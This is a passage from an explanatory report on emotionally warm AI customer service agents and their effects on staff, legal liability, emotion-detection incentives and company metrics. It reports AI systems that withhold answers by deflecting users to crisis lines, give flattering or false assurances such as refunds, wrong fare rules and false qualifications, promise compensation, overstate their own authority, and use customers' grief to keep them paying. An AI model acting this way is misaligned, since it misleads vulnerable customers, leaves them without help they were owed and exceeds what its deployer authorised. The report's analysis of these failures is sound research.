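- **Illness.** A patient may believe that her insurance covers a treatment abroad. If the agent agrees in order to reassure her, she could travel and receive a bill she cannot pay.

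Some of these customers have nobody else to ask, so they have no adviser who might catch a wrong answer. Anthropic found that some people who asked Claude about medication, immigration or credit card debt said they could not get or afford a professional.

Evidence is mixed on whether distress itself makes models less accurate. Shi and colleagues tested two original models and four retrained versions on factual questions wrapped in sad, angry, happy or desperate messages. All six became more honest under pressure, which is hard to reconcile with the larger gap that Ibrahim and colleagues found for sadness. But five of the six became less accurate in medical reasoning. One original model sometimes referred users who asked emotional medical questions to crisis support without answering them. A frightened customer who asks whether her policy covers chemotherapy could get a helpline number instead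 of an answer.

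## What happens to the staff who work alongside them

A warm AI agent promises Mrs Lowther an £80 refund. When the money doesn't arrive, she rings again and reaches an employee. He has to tell her that the contract never allowed a refund, and then listen to her describe the kind agent that told her it did. Software may score how sympathetic he sounds during the call.

AI agents can make work worse for staff by leaving them the hardest calls, changing how customers treat them, bringing in software that judges their tone, and threatening their jobs or eroding their skills. AI can also help staff, and some of the evidence for that is stronger than most of the evidence of harm.

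### Fewer calls, but harder ones

The most detailed accounts of harder calls come from South Korea, where banks, card companies and public bodies began using AI to answer customers around 2023 and 2024. In The Korea Times' *What AI overtaking jobs looks like*, Lee Young-sun of Hana Bank says she used to take about 200 calls a day and now takes 120 to 130, but the average call lasts two to three times as long. If these estimates are right, her time on the phone rose by at least a fifth and may have nearly doubled. A doubling seems unlikely for someone who already took 200 calls a day, and she now handles loan enquiries, which may take longer anyway. However, a 2025 survey of 168 call centre workers by the research institute of the Federation of Korean Trade Unions also found that calls had become fewer but longer.

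The AI answers first and settles the simple questions, so employees get the rest. Lee describes older customers who need up to an hour of help with an app. Many callers are also angry by the time they reach an employee. A credit card employee estimates that a quarter of her calls now begin with a complaint about the AI. At the National Tax Service, Nam Mi-kyung often can't tell from the AI's record what a caller wanted, and having to ask again makes the caller angrier.

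The Korea Times' *When AI fails* (2026), published in December, gives a similar account from a bank employee with eight years' experience, under the pseudonym Kim Ji-hyun. She estimates that customers show irritation about three times as often as before the AI arrived, and says they are reluctant to end the call because they fear they won't reach a person again. In a survey by the same trade union institute, 60.8% of call centre workers said their working conditions had worsened after the introduction of digital technologies, including AI.

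That figure covers more than AI, and the newspaper doesn't report how many people answered. A union's institute also has an interest in the result, and employees may remember customers as having behaved better than they did. Still, employees at several organisations describe the same change. Kim Ae-ra of the Korean Women's Development Institute calls the resulting work "patchwork labor", because people have to piece together whatever the AI cannot handle. She argues that the emotional work that reaches them is more concentrated. In Korea, most of those people are women.

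The Korean evidence is mainly about AI that fails, and much less about AI that sounds warm. Some of the systems could barely follow a request, so a more capable agent should leave fewer angry customers for employees to deal with. Warmth could still make employees' work harder. Crolic and colleagues found that angry customers judged a company more harshly after a humanlike chatbot left their problem unsolved. If an agent comforts customers with false promises, an employee also has to withdraw those promises.

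Employees outside Korea also complain about extra work. *Gen Z workers ready to quit over AI* (Blake, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 9,000 people in ten countries. Of the frontline employees who use AI, 49% said it had increased their workload and contributed to their burnout, while 91% of executives said it was making frontline jobs easier. The survey covers all kinds of frontline work, and one of the two organisations behind it, UKG, sells staff-management software.

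The evidence is firmer on what happens when an employee takes over from an AI. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* reports a randomised experiment with 647 workers on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, in August 2024. About half of them supervised an AI agent that handled suitable chats. They could step in on their own initiative or when a monitoring algorithm alerted them.

The algorithm called workers in because of a customer's frustration or doubts in 954 of the 11,069 chats that the AI handled. These chats took 41% longer than similar ones that other workers had handled from the start, and customers rated them 0.93 points lower out of five. The comparison probably exaggerates the damage, because the first group of chats had already gone wrong, while the second was a mix of good and bad ones.

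The workers also tried less hard in these chats. They sent about nine messages after taking over, compared with ten in other handovers, and did less to find out what was wrong or to suggest solutions. Their messages were no less empathetic. The researchers suspect learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because they believe nothing they do will help, but they inferred this from the chats and did not ask the workers how they felt. If they are right, these workers kept up the emotional labour of sounding kind after largely giving up on solving the problem.

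The experiment cannot show whether the Korean complaint about workload is justified. It lasted 17 days, and only about 6% of chats were suitable for the AI. Workers still received the same mix of problems and handled the same number of chats at once.

### Calls from customers' AI assistants

In November 2026, Korean financial call centres began receiving calls from AI assistants acting for customers. Kim Ji-hyun told The Korea Times that she received about one a week at first, and two or three a day within two weeks.

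Identity checks cause much of the trouble. A bank has to confirm it is dealing with the actual customer before it will, for example, reopen certain savings accounts. One assistant told Kim that it could verify the customer's identity itself, and she explained at length why it could not. It then said the customer was too busy to talk and asked the call centre to ring them directly, so Kim left her queue of waiting calls to ring the customer.

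An AI assistant probably won't swear at Kim, as some customers do. But it doesn't get tired or embarrassed, so it can keep asking long after most people would have given up. Kim is still expected to be warm towards it. She was about to end one call with her usual "Have a nice day" when she hesitated, unsure who she would be saying it to.

This is one employee's account of the first few weeks, so it is too early to judge how much work these calls will create. If people start using personal agents to cancel contracts, retention desks could receive a large number of these calls.

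### Whether friendly AI makes people treat employees worse

A customer might also treat an employee worse because the AI seemed human, even if the AI worked well. Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, propose that this happens through mind perception. When a machine seems able to feel, people place it closer to the human category. They still think it has much less of a mind than a person, so grouping it with people lowers their view of people in general. Psychologists call this assimilation. In the same way, people trust politicians in general less after thinking about one caught in a scandal.

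In the first experiment, 195 people watched a video of a robot either dancing or doing parkour, then rated three ideas: replacing factory workers' meals with shakes, housing workers in tiny capsule rooms, and tracking warehouse workers with wristbands. People who saw the robot dance thought it had more of a mind and supported the ideas more, averaging 3.04 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.64 for those who saw it do parkour. Neither group was enthusiastic, and the difference for the wristbands alone was not significant.

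The table shows the main results of all five experiments. "Dehumanisation" is a seven-point score for how far participants thought people in general lacked human qualities, such as depth or self-restraint.

| What participants saw | What the researchers measured | More emotional AI | Less emotional AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot dancing or doing parkour (195 people) | Support for harsh treatment of workers (1–7) | 3.04 | 2.64 |
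| The same videos, with the robot's abilities described as comparable to a person's | Dehumanisation (1–7) | 3.32 | 2.99 |
| The same videos, with the robot described as having X-ray and thermal vision | Dehumanisation (1–7) | 2.83 | 3.16 |
| A description of an AI therapist or a survey-analysis program | Dehumanisation (1–7) | 3.12 | 2.86 |
| An article on how well or badly AI understands emotion (280 people) | Chose an Amazon gift card after reading about harsh conditions in its warehouses | 65% | 52% |
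| A description of a customer service assistant (331 people) | Gave a 25-cent bonus to a fund for service employees' mental health | 37% | 50% |

The reversal in the third row is the best evidence for the proposed mechanism. When the robot's abilities were clearly nonhuman, people who watched it dance saw other people as *more* human than people who watched it do parkour did. If participants had only felt that machines were outdoing people, the more powerful robot should have made them see people as even less human.

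Emotional ability also seems to matter more than intelligence. A third group in the therapist experiment read about an AI that diagnosed illnesses. They rated it as better able to think and plan than the survey program, but did not dehumanise people more. If this is right, an agent that adjusts its tone to a customer's feelings carries a risk that an equally intelligent but businesslike one does not.

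The last experiment is the closest to call-centre work. Some participants read about an assistant that picks up nuances in a customer's voice and adapts to their emotional needs. The others read about one that summarises the customer's details so that the customer doesn't have to repeat them to a human operator. Participants then rated a typical operator on a scale from an object with no intelligence (0) to a fully mature human (100). The average rating was 83.7 in the first group and 88.3 in the second.

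A weakness of this comparison is that only the second description mentioned a human operator, which may have made people think about operators just before the researchers asked them to donate. Similarly, the less flattering article in the gift card experiment said that AI lacks human empathy, which reflects well on humans. In both cases, the less emotional version may have made people more considerate, and the emotional version may have had little effect. The therapist experiment largely avoids this problem, but it found a difference of only about a quarter of a point.

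The effects are all small, roughly 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations. Participants watched videos or read descriptions, and none talked to an AI or an employee. Choosing a gift card is also very different from shouting at someone on the phone. The title of LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse*, a summary from Kim's university, therefore overstates what the experiments found. The experiments also don't show how long the effect lasts.

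Frustration is a simpler explanation than dehumanisation for the abuse that Korean employees describe, but both could contribute. A customer who has spent ten minutes with a gentle machine that didn't help may be angry and also slightly less inclined to think of the next voice as a person's. Some customers ask employees outright whether they are speaking to a human.

### Software that scores employees' tone

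Companies can use the same technology on their employees as on their customers. *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) draws on a November 2025 survey of more than 700 call centre workers in Britain and interviews with union representatives from eight call centres. In telecoms and finance, 81.3% of agents work under constant voice recording, which typically includes sentiment analysis. This figure does not show exactly how many have their sentiment scored. Call centres recorded calls long before they used AI, but software can now score every call.

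The case for scoring every call is reasonable. A supervisor who listens to three calls a month may happen to choose the worst three, while software can cover all of them, apply the same standard to each, and show where training is needed. But some employees' scores fell without explanation after the software was introduced, and they couldn't find out how to improve them. Developers and managers usually say the software assesses only the technical content of a conversation. Union representatives doubt this, and many suspect the software penalises certain accents or disadvantages neurodivergent employees. These are suspicions, not test results, but employees can hardly check them without seeing the scoring criteria.

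The scores can also affect pay. Union representatives reported that measures linked to sentiment can change an employee's bonus by up to 40%. An employee whose bonus is normally £250 a month could therefore lose up to £100 of it.

Sentiment scores could become particularly unfair once an AI handles the easy calls. A conversation with a widow, or with a customer who has just spent ten minutes arguing with the AI, will contain more unhappy words than a request for a new password. Unless the score is adjusted for the type of call, employees could lose pay because the company changed which customers reach them.

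Korean employees describe scoring in more detail in The Korea Times. Team leaders used to choose two or three calls and listen to them. Some companies now use software that checks the pitch of the voice, the use of "cushion words" such as "That must have been inconvenient", and the balance between two polite styles of speech. One system deducted points because it mistook the number 18 for a swear word. Managers use the results to rank employees and set their pay.

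Scoring of this kind changes emotional labour. The flight attendants Hochschild studied had to display warmth, but no one measured it in every sentence. An employee who knows that the software counts cushion words may say "That must have been inconvenient" to Mrs Lowther about her husband's death, because staying silent would not raise his score. This would make him sound more like the AI agent she has just spoken to.

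Some employers already use AI to monitor staff conversations with bereaved people. *Co-op Legal Services uses AI to score every customer call* (2026), which relays a report in *The Guardian*, describes a system that assesses more than 50 aspects of each call and gives managers a pass or fail result. The employees handle enquiries about wills and probate, and one called the constant monitoring "dystopian". The Co-op said it did not recognise the criticism, and that the system helps staff provide "empathetic expert guidance" and does not make decisions. The company also uses it to improve sales. It is unclear whether any of the aspects assessed involve emotion detection.

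In some of the British call centres, employees can ask a manager to review a call that the software marked down, while in others this is difficult. Pannini and Benassi found that employees felt less negative about sentiment analysis where they could challenge scores more easily and a manager could correct mistakes. Workplaces that allow this may also be better in other ways, so the right to a review may not explain the whole difference. Reviews also depend on managers understanding the scores, and many seemed to have only a limited grasp of them. Many companies had consulted employees only after deciding to adopt the software. Britain has no AI-specific law on these practices, whereas the EU bans most emotion recognition at work.

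### Jobs and skills

So far, fewer companies have cut customer service jobs because of AI than many people expected. Gibson (2026), in *AI's effect on customer service headcount*, reports on a Gartner survey of 275 service leaders. Only 21% said their organisations had reduced the number of human agents because of AI, and those cuts averaged 16.7% over the previous 18 months. If the other organisations made no such cuts, the average cut across the whole sample was about 3.5%.

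Employees can still have good reason to worry. In the same survey, 45% of leaders reported a hiring freeze and 39% were moving agents to other parts of the business. Neither has to involve redundancies, but colleagues who leave may not be replaced, and the calls left for remaining staff may get harder. But 71% of leaders were moving agents into different roles within customer service, and more than half had hired specialists to support AI projects.

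In Gartner's survey, 7% of leaders said they had rehired people after earlier staff cuts, and 11% planned to do so within 18 months. Gartner analyst Kathy Ross says that some companies cut staff because they expect AI to do the work, before it has shown that it can. The remaining employees may then be unable to cover the work that AI can't do.

Bizhankook's *Rising Complaints, Falling Jobs* reports a plan to cut the Korea Student Aid Foundation's outsourced counsellors from 199 to 148 and move the work from Seoul to Daegu. The plan came seven months after the foundation introduced AI throughout its call centre service. The foundation had reported that the AI handled 91.5% of customers in calls about overdue loans without a human. Counsellors said that their workload had increased and that customers often abused them verbally because it was hard to reach a human.

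About 240 outsourced workers at Kookmin Bank received dismissal notices in 2023 but kept their jobs after unions and politicians protested. Kim Hyun-ju, an employee and union leader there, told The Korea Times that company officials now thank her for helping to stop such layoffs, because they might otherwise have been short of staff.

Korean employees also helped build the systems that threaten their jobs. Several financial companies had them save and correct transcripts of their calls, sometimes for a bonus, and later used the transcripts to train the AI. "I just trained AI to take my place with my own mouth," said Hyun Jin-ah, who spent 12 years answering calls for Hana Bank.

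There is less evidence on loss of skill. The Alibaba researchers warn that staff who only supervise AI and no longer serve customers from start to finish may gradually lose their understanding of customers' problems. They did not measure this, and a 17-day experiment could hardly have detected it. New employees may face a different problem, because they usually practise on simple calls. If the AI takes those, a trainee's first call could be as difficult as one from Mrs Lowther's son, ringing for the third time about a dead man's bill.

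### When AI helps the employee

AI can also work in the background while an employee talks to the customer. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer service agents at a company that gradually introduced an AI assistant. The assistant monitored their chats with customers and suggested replies based on what had worked in similar conversations. The agents could use, edit or ignore its suggestions.

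Human agents with the AI assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained the most, probably because the assistant's suggestions passed on the habits of the best agents. The most experienced agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. Customers became more polite and asked for a manager less often. Agents, especially newer ones, were also less likely to leave.

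Customers behaved better and turnover fell, which suggests that the job became more bearable, although neither directly measures stress or exhaustion. The researchers did not assign the assistant at random, but they could compare agents who had it with colleagues still waiting for it. Because the study covered so many agents working on real problems, it is much stronger evidence than employees' estimates of how customers have changed. However, the agents provided technical support for software, where a good suggestion can often solve the whole problem. A suggested reply may help less when an employee has to refuse a widow a refund.

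An assistant can also create work. In *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant* (2025), call centre employees describe having to learn the system, adapt to its mistakes and make its output meet the company's compliance rules. The assistant picked out the relevant details well when callers rambled, but it sometimes produced redundant or inaccurate text, which frustrated employees when they were already busy or stressed.

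Automated feedback has also helped some employees, under conditions quite different from those in the British call centres. *AI feedback helped some customer service agents in a workplace study* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a field experiment at an American software company. The researchers built a model that predicts a customer's satisfaction from the transcript, the length of the call, interruptions and speech patterns. One group of agents received the usual coaching. Others could also see daily feedback on a dashboard, and some saw how they compared with their team's average.

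Offering the feedback had little effect overall. Agents who chose to look at it improved, but less so when the dashboard also compared them with colleagues. Those who looked may already have been keener to improve, so making everyone check their scores might achieve nothing. The researchers also measured improvement by the model's predicted ratings rather than customers' own. Three of the researchers were current or former employees of the company.

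Employees may also react to knowing that a machine is judging them. *Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (2021) reports another field experiment, which found that AI feedback could raise productivity because it was of higher quality, but that telling employees it came from AI lowered their productivity. Hiding the AI's role to avoid this effect would be risky, since the British employees already distrust scores that nobody explains to them.

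AI could also protect employees from abuse by dealing with furious customers itself. The Alibaba experiment partly tested this. In 35% of the chats that the AI handled, no employee had to take over, and customers rated these chats 0.86 points lower than similar ones with a human. These customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem, so although the AI absorbed some dissatisfaction, it may also have caused much of it. When the AI failed to calm a customer down, an employee had to deal with that customer later, when the customer was angrier. A fair test of whether AI protects employees would measure all the abuse that reaches them, not only the abuse that the AI intercepts.

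The experiment did find a modest benefit for workers' other chats. Workers who supervised the AI received ratings 0.09 points higher and finished 1.8% faster in chats they handled entirely themselves. They switched away from these chats less often, which may have helped them concentrate. The random assignment makes the evidence for this benefit fairly convincing.

### Why taking the easy calls is different

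An assistant that suggests replies changes how each call goes, while an agent that answers the routine calls leaves employees with the non-routine ones, which can make their job harder even if every call goes as well as before.

Suppose an employee spends 400 minutes a day on the phone, taking 40 routine calls of four minutes each and 20 difficult calls of 12 minutes each. If suggested replies shorten every call by a tenth, he can finish the same calls in 360 minutes. Even if the company fills the saved time with more calls, he takes about 66 a day, 22 of them difficult.

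Now suppose an AI agent takes all the routine calls, and the company fills his 400 minutes with difficult ones. He takes 33 calls, down by almost half, but handles two-thirds more difficult ones than before. He has also lost the password resets that gave him a few minutes to recover after a bad call.

A manager who looks only at the number of calls will think the work has become lighter. Lee Young-sun says this happens at her bank, where the company sees fewer calls per employee and concludes that it needs fewer employees.

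If the company combines both kinds of AI, the suggested replies shorten the difficult calls too, so he can fit in 37 of them. The replies would have made his old job easier, but now they expose him to more distressed customers unless the company gives him some of the time saved. If it kept him at his original 20 difficult calls, he would have 184 minutes a day for breaks, training or a longer conversation with someone like Mrs Lowther.

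These numbers are invented, and real calls don't divide so neatly. Some employees may prefer difficult calls to repetitive ones, especially if they have the time and authority to solve the problem. The Alibaba workers kept their ordinary chats while they supervised the AI, which may be one reason their other work did not suffer. The researchers suspect that people who dealt only with the AI's failures would notice customers' frustration sooner but be at greater risk of emotional exhaustion.

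## Risks to the organisation that deploys them

If Mrs Lowther complains after an employee tells her that the company doesn't owe her £80, a court or tribunal may have to decide whether the company is responsible for what its AI agent promised. A tribunal in Canada has already ruled on a similar question, also after a bereavement.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, the lower prices the airline offers after a death in the immediate family. According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the chatbot replied that customers who needed to travel immediately or had "already travelled" could apply for the lower rate within 90 days of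 the ticket's issue. But the words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept requests after the trip.

Moffatt also telephoned the airline, and an employee said the bereavement fare would be about C$380 each way. There is no evidence that the employee mentioned when customers had to apply. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, for C$794.98 and C$845.38, and applied for the refund on 17 November. After months of emails, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link. Moffatt then brought a claim.

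Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It also argued that the correct rule was available elsewhere on its website and that its contract terms ruled out the claim.

Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, treated it as negligent misrepresentation. This requires a duty of care, a false or misleading statement made carelessly, and a customer who reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Rivers called the airline's first argument "a remarkable submission", because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He found that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada had not explained why customers should check one part of the site against another, and it had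 not supplied the contract terms it was relying on.

Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice for the full fare, and awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. (The decision contains two C$10 slips in arithmetic. Without them, the damages would have been C$670.88.)

The case was about accuracy. Nothing in the decision suggests that the chatbot was especially warm, and Rivers said it made no difference whether the information came from a chatbot or an ordinary web page. Emotional design matters only indirectly. If warmth training makes models less accurate with sad users, as Ibrahim and colleagues found, a company with a warm agent risks giving customers wrong information more often, and bereaved customers are among the most likely to receive it.

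Mrs Lowther's claim would be weaker than Moffatt's. The tribunal aimed to put Moffatt in the position they would have been in without the false statement. Mrs Lowther had already paid for the sports channels when the agent promised her £80, so believing the promise may have caused her only disappointment. If she had renewed her contract because of it, she would have a loss to claim for. A British court would apply its own law, but it would probably also ask what she did because of the promise.

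### Later rulings

In May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany reached a similar result against a company that runs beauty clinics. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that brought the case, has published the judgment. A visitor to the company's website had asked its chatbot whether the two doctors who manage the company, known as Dr Rick and Dr Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot falsely replied that they were and asked whether the visitor would like to book an appointment.

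The company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that no human had decided on the answer. It said an outside firm had built, configured and trained the chatbot, using only the company's own texts, none of which contained the false claim. It added that people know AI makes mistakes. The court considered the chatbot a technical means of communicating with customers and found that the company had enough control over it. As evidence, it cited how easily the company had corrected the chatbot after the complaint by adding an instruction and a filter for the word "specialist".

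The association won an order forbidding the false claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each future breach, without having to find a patient who had lost money. The ruling was not yet final in June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

Later that month, another German court, LG München I (2026), held that the AI summaries in Google's search engine count as Google's own content. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) welcomes the ruling as the kind of accountability people need. The ruling concerned false statements about other businesses, so it is less relevant to customer service than the Hamm case.

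A Chinese court decided differently in January 2026. A man named Liang had asked an AI system about a university, and it invented a campus. When he challenged this, the system promised to compensate him if it was wrong and suggested that he sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there and lost. According to Sixth Tone, the court held that an AI cannot make legally binding declarations of its own, and that the developer had not authorised it to make any on the company's behalf. The judgment is final. The law firm Gowling WLG describes the Chinese approach as based on fault and "pragmatic on accuracy".

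The Hangzhou decision would probably not protect a broadband company. Liang had asked a general-purpose system about a university that its provider did not run. A company that sets up an agent to discuss its own contracts, and gives it tools to issue refunds, will find it much harder to argue that it never authorised the agent to speak on its behalf.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may in effect be holding companies liable for their chatbots however careful the companies were (strict liability). The law firm had found no similar American decision by June 2026. The Canadian case does not quite impose strict liability, because the tribunal found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care. The airline had told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked. A company with records of careful testing might have a better defence.

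Some of these disputes never reach a court. In 2026, Zack Giacomelli wanted to sell his car back to BMW Toronto and received texts from "Quinn", a chatbot that expressed sympathy for his car troubles (Harris, 2026, *Dealership revoked offer to buy back customer's BMW, blaming wayward AI chatbot*). He got an offer of C$27,162.79, which the dealership then withdrew. The Drive reports that the dealership reinstated the offer after CBC News contacted it. The sales manager said an employee's miscommunication had led the chatbot to mistake the amount Giacomelli still owed for the amount the dealership would pay. Giacomelli said he felt embarrassed and angry at having negotiated with a bot. The same mistake on a web form might have embarrassed him less, though it would have cost the dealership just as much.

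### Customers who feign anger

An agent that responds to emotion can also cost a company money by rewarding customers who fake it. Suppose a broadband company gives a £20 credit to any caller whom its software classifies as angry, and a calm customer would accept the effort and embarrassment of feigning anger for £5. If feigned anger earns the credit 90% of the time, it brings in £18 on average, and the customer is £13 better off after subtracting the £5. If it earns the credit only 20% of the time, it brings in £4 on average, and the customer is £1 worse off. The customer gains on average only if the chance of getting the credit is above 25%.

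In this example, a weak detector seems better for the company because it removes customers' reason to fake anger. But it also means that four in five of the customers who really are angry don't get the credit, and some of them may leave.

*When Emotion AI Meets Strategic Users* (Yu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) analyses the problem using game theory, the mathematics of decisions in which each side anticipates the other's. An earlier version in Yu's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms and User Behaviors* (2023), sets out the full model. The company first chooses how much compensation each level of detected anger will earn. Each customer then decides how angry to sound. The company wants to match the compensation to how upset the customer naturally is, but it sees only the software's reading of how angry the customer sounds, and that reading includes random error. It also cannot see how easily a particular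 customer can fake anger.

A good actor and a furious customer may show the same signs of anger, so a detector that measures those signs more precisely may still be unable to tell them apart.

In this model, compensation rises gradually with detected anger, and exaggerating gets harder the further a customer goes. The customer's best choice is to exaggerate by *s* × *β* × *γ* ÷ 2, where *β* is the compensation for each extra point of detected anger, *s* is how much the customer values compensation, and *γ* is how easily the customer can exaggerate.

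Suppose, for example, that *s* and *γ* are both 1 and the company pays £4 for each point of anger. Exaggerating by one, two or three points then takes effort equivalent to £1, £4 or £9 and brings in £4, £8 or £12. The net gains are £3, £4 and £3, so the customer gains most by exaggerating by two points. If the company pays only £2 a point, the customer gains most by exaggerating by one.

The company can anticipate this and, if everyone exaggerates by two points, lower everyone's basic compensation by £8. The average customer then receives no more than before, and has spent £4 worth of effort on acting. Yu calls this a "rat race" in *How Can (A)I Help You?*, an article from Texas McCombs at the University of Texas. Customers who are upset but can't or won't perform lose the most. Mrs Lowther, speaking quietly, could receive £8 less than she would if nobody exaggerated.

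According to the thesis, a company should usually keep using emotion detection but give it less weight than it would if customers were honest. On a private phone call, where nobody else hears the anger, the company always benefits from giving the detector some weight, even if it is noisy and customers exaggerate. In public channels such as reviews, exaggerated anger can put off other customers. If that damage is large enough, the company does best to ignore emotion and make everyone the same offer.

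In the thesis, a company with a slightly weaker detector also gives emotion less weight, and customers exaggerate less and are better off on average, but the company always does worse. These results contradict the conclusion that the £20 example seems to support. Whether society gains overall depends on the case, but a gain is more likely when customers have a lot at stake. When Texas McCombs says that "weak beats strong", it means this social benefit, not the company's profit.

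The difference comes from the form of the reward. Yu notes that noise can help the company in a different model, published by Braverman and Garg in 2020, in which the reward is all or nothing and trying for it has a fixed cost. The example of the £20 credit and the £5 effort has both features. A company that pays a flat credit for visible anger might therefore benefit from a less reliable detector, while one that adjusts its compensation gradually would not. In either case, reducing the reward for anger seems better than deliberately using poor software. The published article also finds that noise may raise profits when a company uses emotion AI to monitor its employees, who can feign warmth much as customers feign anger.

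These mathematical results show what calculating customers would do if they knew the rule. Real customers may not know it, or may dislike faking emotion. *Chatbots in Disguise* reports two laboratory experiments based on a food delivery platform, in which participants complained to a service agent. They behaved significantly strategically only when they were not told whether the agent was human or a chatbot. Earlier experiments by Eduardo Andrade and Teck-Hua Ho found that exaggerating emotions can improve a deal but can also backfire (ScienceBlog's *Consumer anger pays off*).

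The model also assumes that the detector's errors do not depend on the kind of customer calling. If the software tends to mistake certain accents for anger, some groups would receive more than others even if nobody pretended to be angry, and lowering the reward would reduce this unfairness but not remove it.

Personal AI assistants could make the problem worse. An assistant that phones a company on a customer's behalf can sound furious without any effort from the customer. In the £20 example, the cost of feigning anger would fall from £5 to almost nothing, so it would be worth doing even for a 20% chance of the credit. Korean call centres have started to receive calls from such assistants, though there is no sign yet that the assistants feign emotion.

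### Targets that hide harm

Yu links the exaggeration to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The law also applies to the figures companies use to judge their agents.

The containment rate, for example, can rise when service gets worse. This could happen if a redesign made it harder for callers to ask for an employee.

| | Before the redesign | After the redesign |
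|---|---|---|
| Solved by the agent | 600 | 590 |
| Caller gave up | 100 | 190 |
| Reached an employee | 300 | 220 |
| Containment rate | 70% | 78% |

The agent now solves slightly fewer problems, but the containment rate has risen by eight points. If each call to an employee costs £6, the company saves £480 a week. It would lose more than that if three of the extra 90 people who gave up stopped buying from the company and each had been worth £200. The saving appears in the service budget the same week, but the lost sales appear in the sales figures months later, and nothing there links them to the redesign.

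Real figures can be just as hard to interpret. The Korea Student Aid Foundation reported a very high containment rate for calls about overdue loans, while its counsellors were dealing with customers angry at how hard it was to reach a human. Alibaba customers whose chats stayed with the AI contacted customer service again no more often than others, which could mean that the AI had solved their problem or that they had given up.

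A company that relies on satisfaction scores can miss these problems. Customers who hang up in frustration often never see the survey, and those who do see it can only rate what they noticed. The steered shoppers in the bookshop experiment were pleased with the service, and most noticed no bias.

Retention figures have a similar weakness. Mrs Lowther counts as a success whether she keeps the sports package because she likes it or because she never understood that she could cancel. Some pressure eventually drives customers away, as needy farewells may on companion apps, but subtler tactics may not.

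A company that compares versions of an agent on these figures could therefore choose one that gives slightly vaguer answers about cancelling. The manager who approves it may believe that customers prefer it.

### Cutting staff and reversing the decision

Misleading figures can also lead a company to cut too many staff. In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice agent, which it said had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said calls were rising, and that the bank was offering staff overtime and having team leaders answer the phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologised and reversed the cuts, admitting that its assessment had not adequately considered everything relevant to the business.

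The bank said it had been wrong to conclude that it no longer needed the 45 jobs. It did not say that the voice agent had failed or that customers disliked it. The bank probably gave too much weight to the number of calls the agent had taken and too little to the work that remained. But it is unclear from the public dispute whether the agent caused calls to rise.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, went further in using AI and only partly reversed course. In February 2024 it said its assistant, built with OpenAI, had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always speak to a human. It also kept expanding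 the assistant, which it said in November 2025 was doing the work of 853 agents.

Klarna's own account supports the conclusion that it had too few people for the cases in which customers needed one. News reports often go further and cite the company as proof that replacing service staff with AI doesn't work. Neither company blamed simulated empathy, so these reversals are evidence about staffing, not emotional design. They may also be unusual, since few service leaders in the Gartner survey had rehired people after cuts. However, companies that regret their cuts may avoid rehiring because it would reveal that regret.

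Rehiring is harder when the people who left knew how to handle the difficult calls. The Commonwealth Bank employees could mostly return to their jobs because the bank reversed its decision within weeks.

### Nobody owns the emotional effect

An agent's emotional effect on customers results from choices by several companies and departments. The division of work varies, but a typical arrangement might look like this.

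| Who | What they choose | What they are likely to check |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How friendly and how compliant the model is | General tests of safety and ability |
| Software supplier | The model, the voice and any emotion detection | Whether calls connect and tasks finish |
| Marketing team | The agent's name, personality and tone | Whether it suits the brand |
| Sales or retention team | Targets and offers | How many customers stay or buy |
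| Service team | When to hand over to an employee | Containment and satisfaction |
| Legal team | Required and forbidden wording | False or unlawful statements |

Each team can do careful work and still contribute to a harmful call. Marketing asks for a gentle voice, which suits a grieving customer. The retention team sets a target for keeping customers, as it did for human staff. The legal team approves "There's no rush at all" because the sentence is true. In one conversation, these choices may combine so that the agent uses a customer's grief to keep her paying, even if nobody decided that it should.

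The Hamm case involved a similar gap, but over a factual error. According to the company, its own texts were correct and an outside firm had built the chatbot from them, so nobody had written the false answer. An emotional effect such as guilt is harder to trace than a false qualification, and a company can't prevent it by blocking a single word, as it could with "specialist".

One party can also change how the agent affects customers without the others knowing. Jiang and colleagues found that some models push a company's option far more readily than others. A supplier that switched models to save money could therefore greatly increase the pressure on customers, even if the company's instructions stayed the same. The retention team would see better results that month and might attribute them to its new offer.

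Contracts can settle who pays if something goes wrong, but customers will usually complain to the company whose name the agent used. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article on American law, argues that this company should carry the risk because it chose to use the chatbot and is best placed to prevent harm. DLA Piper warns that companies may not be able to avoid liability by blaming a developer or supplier.

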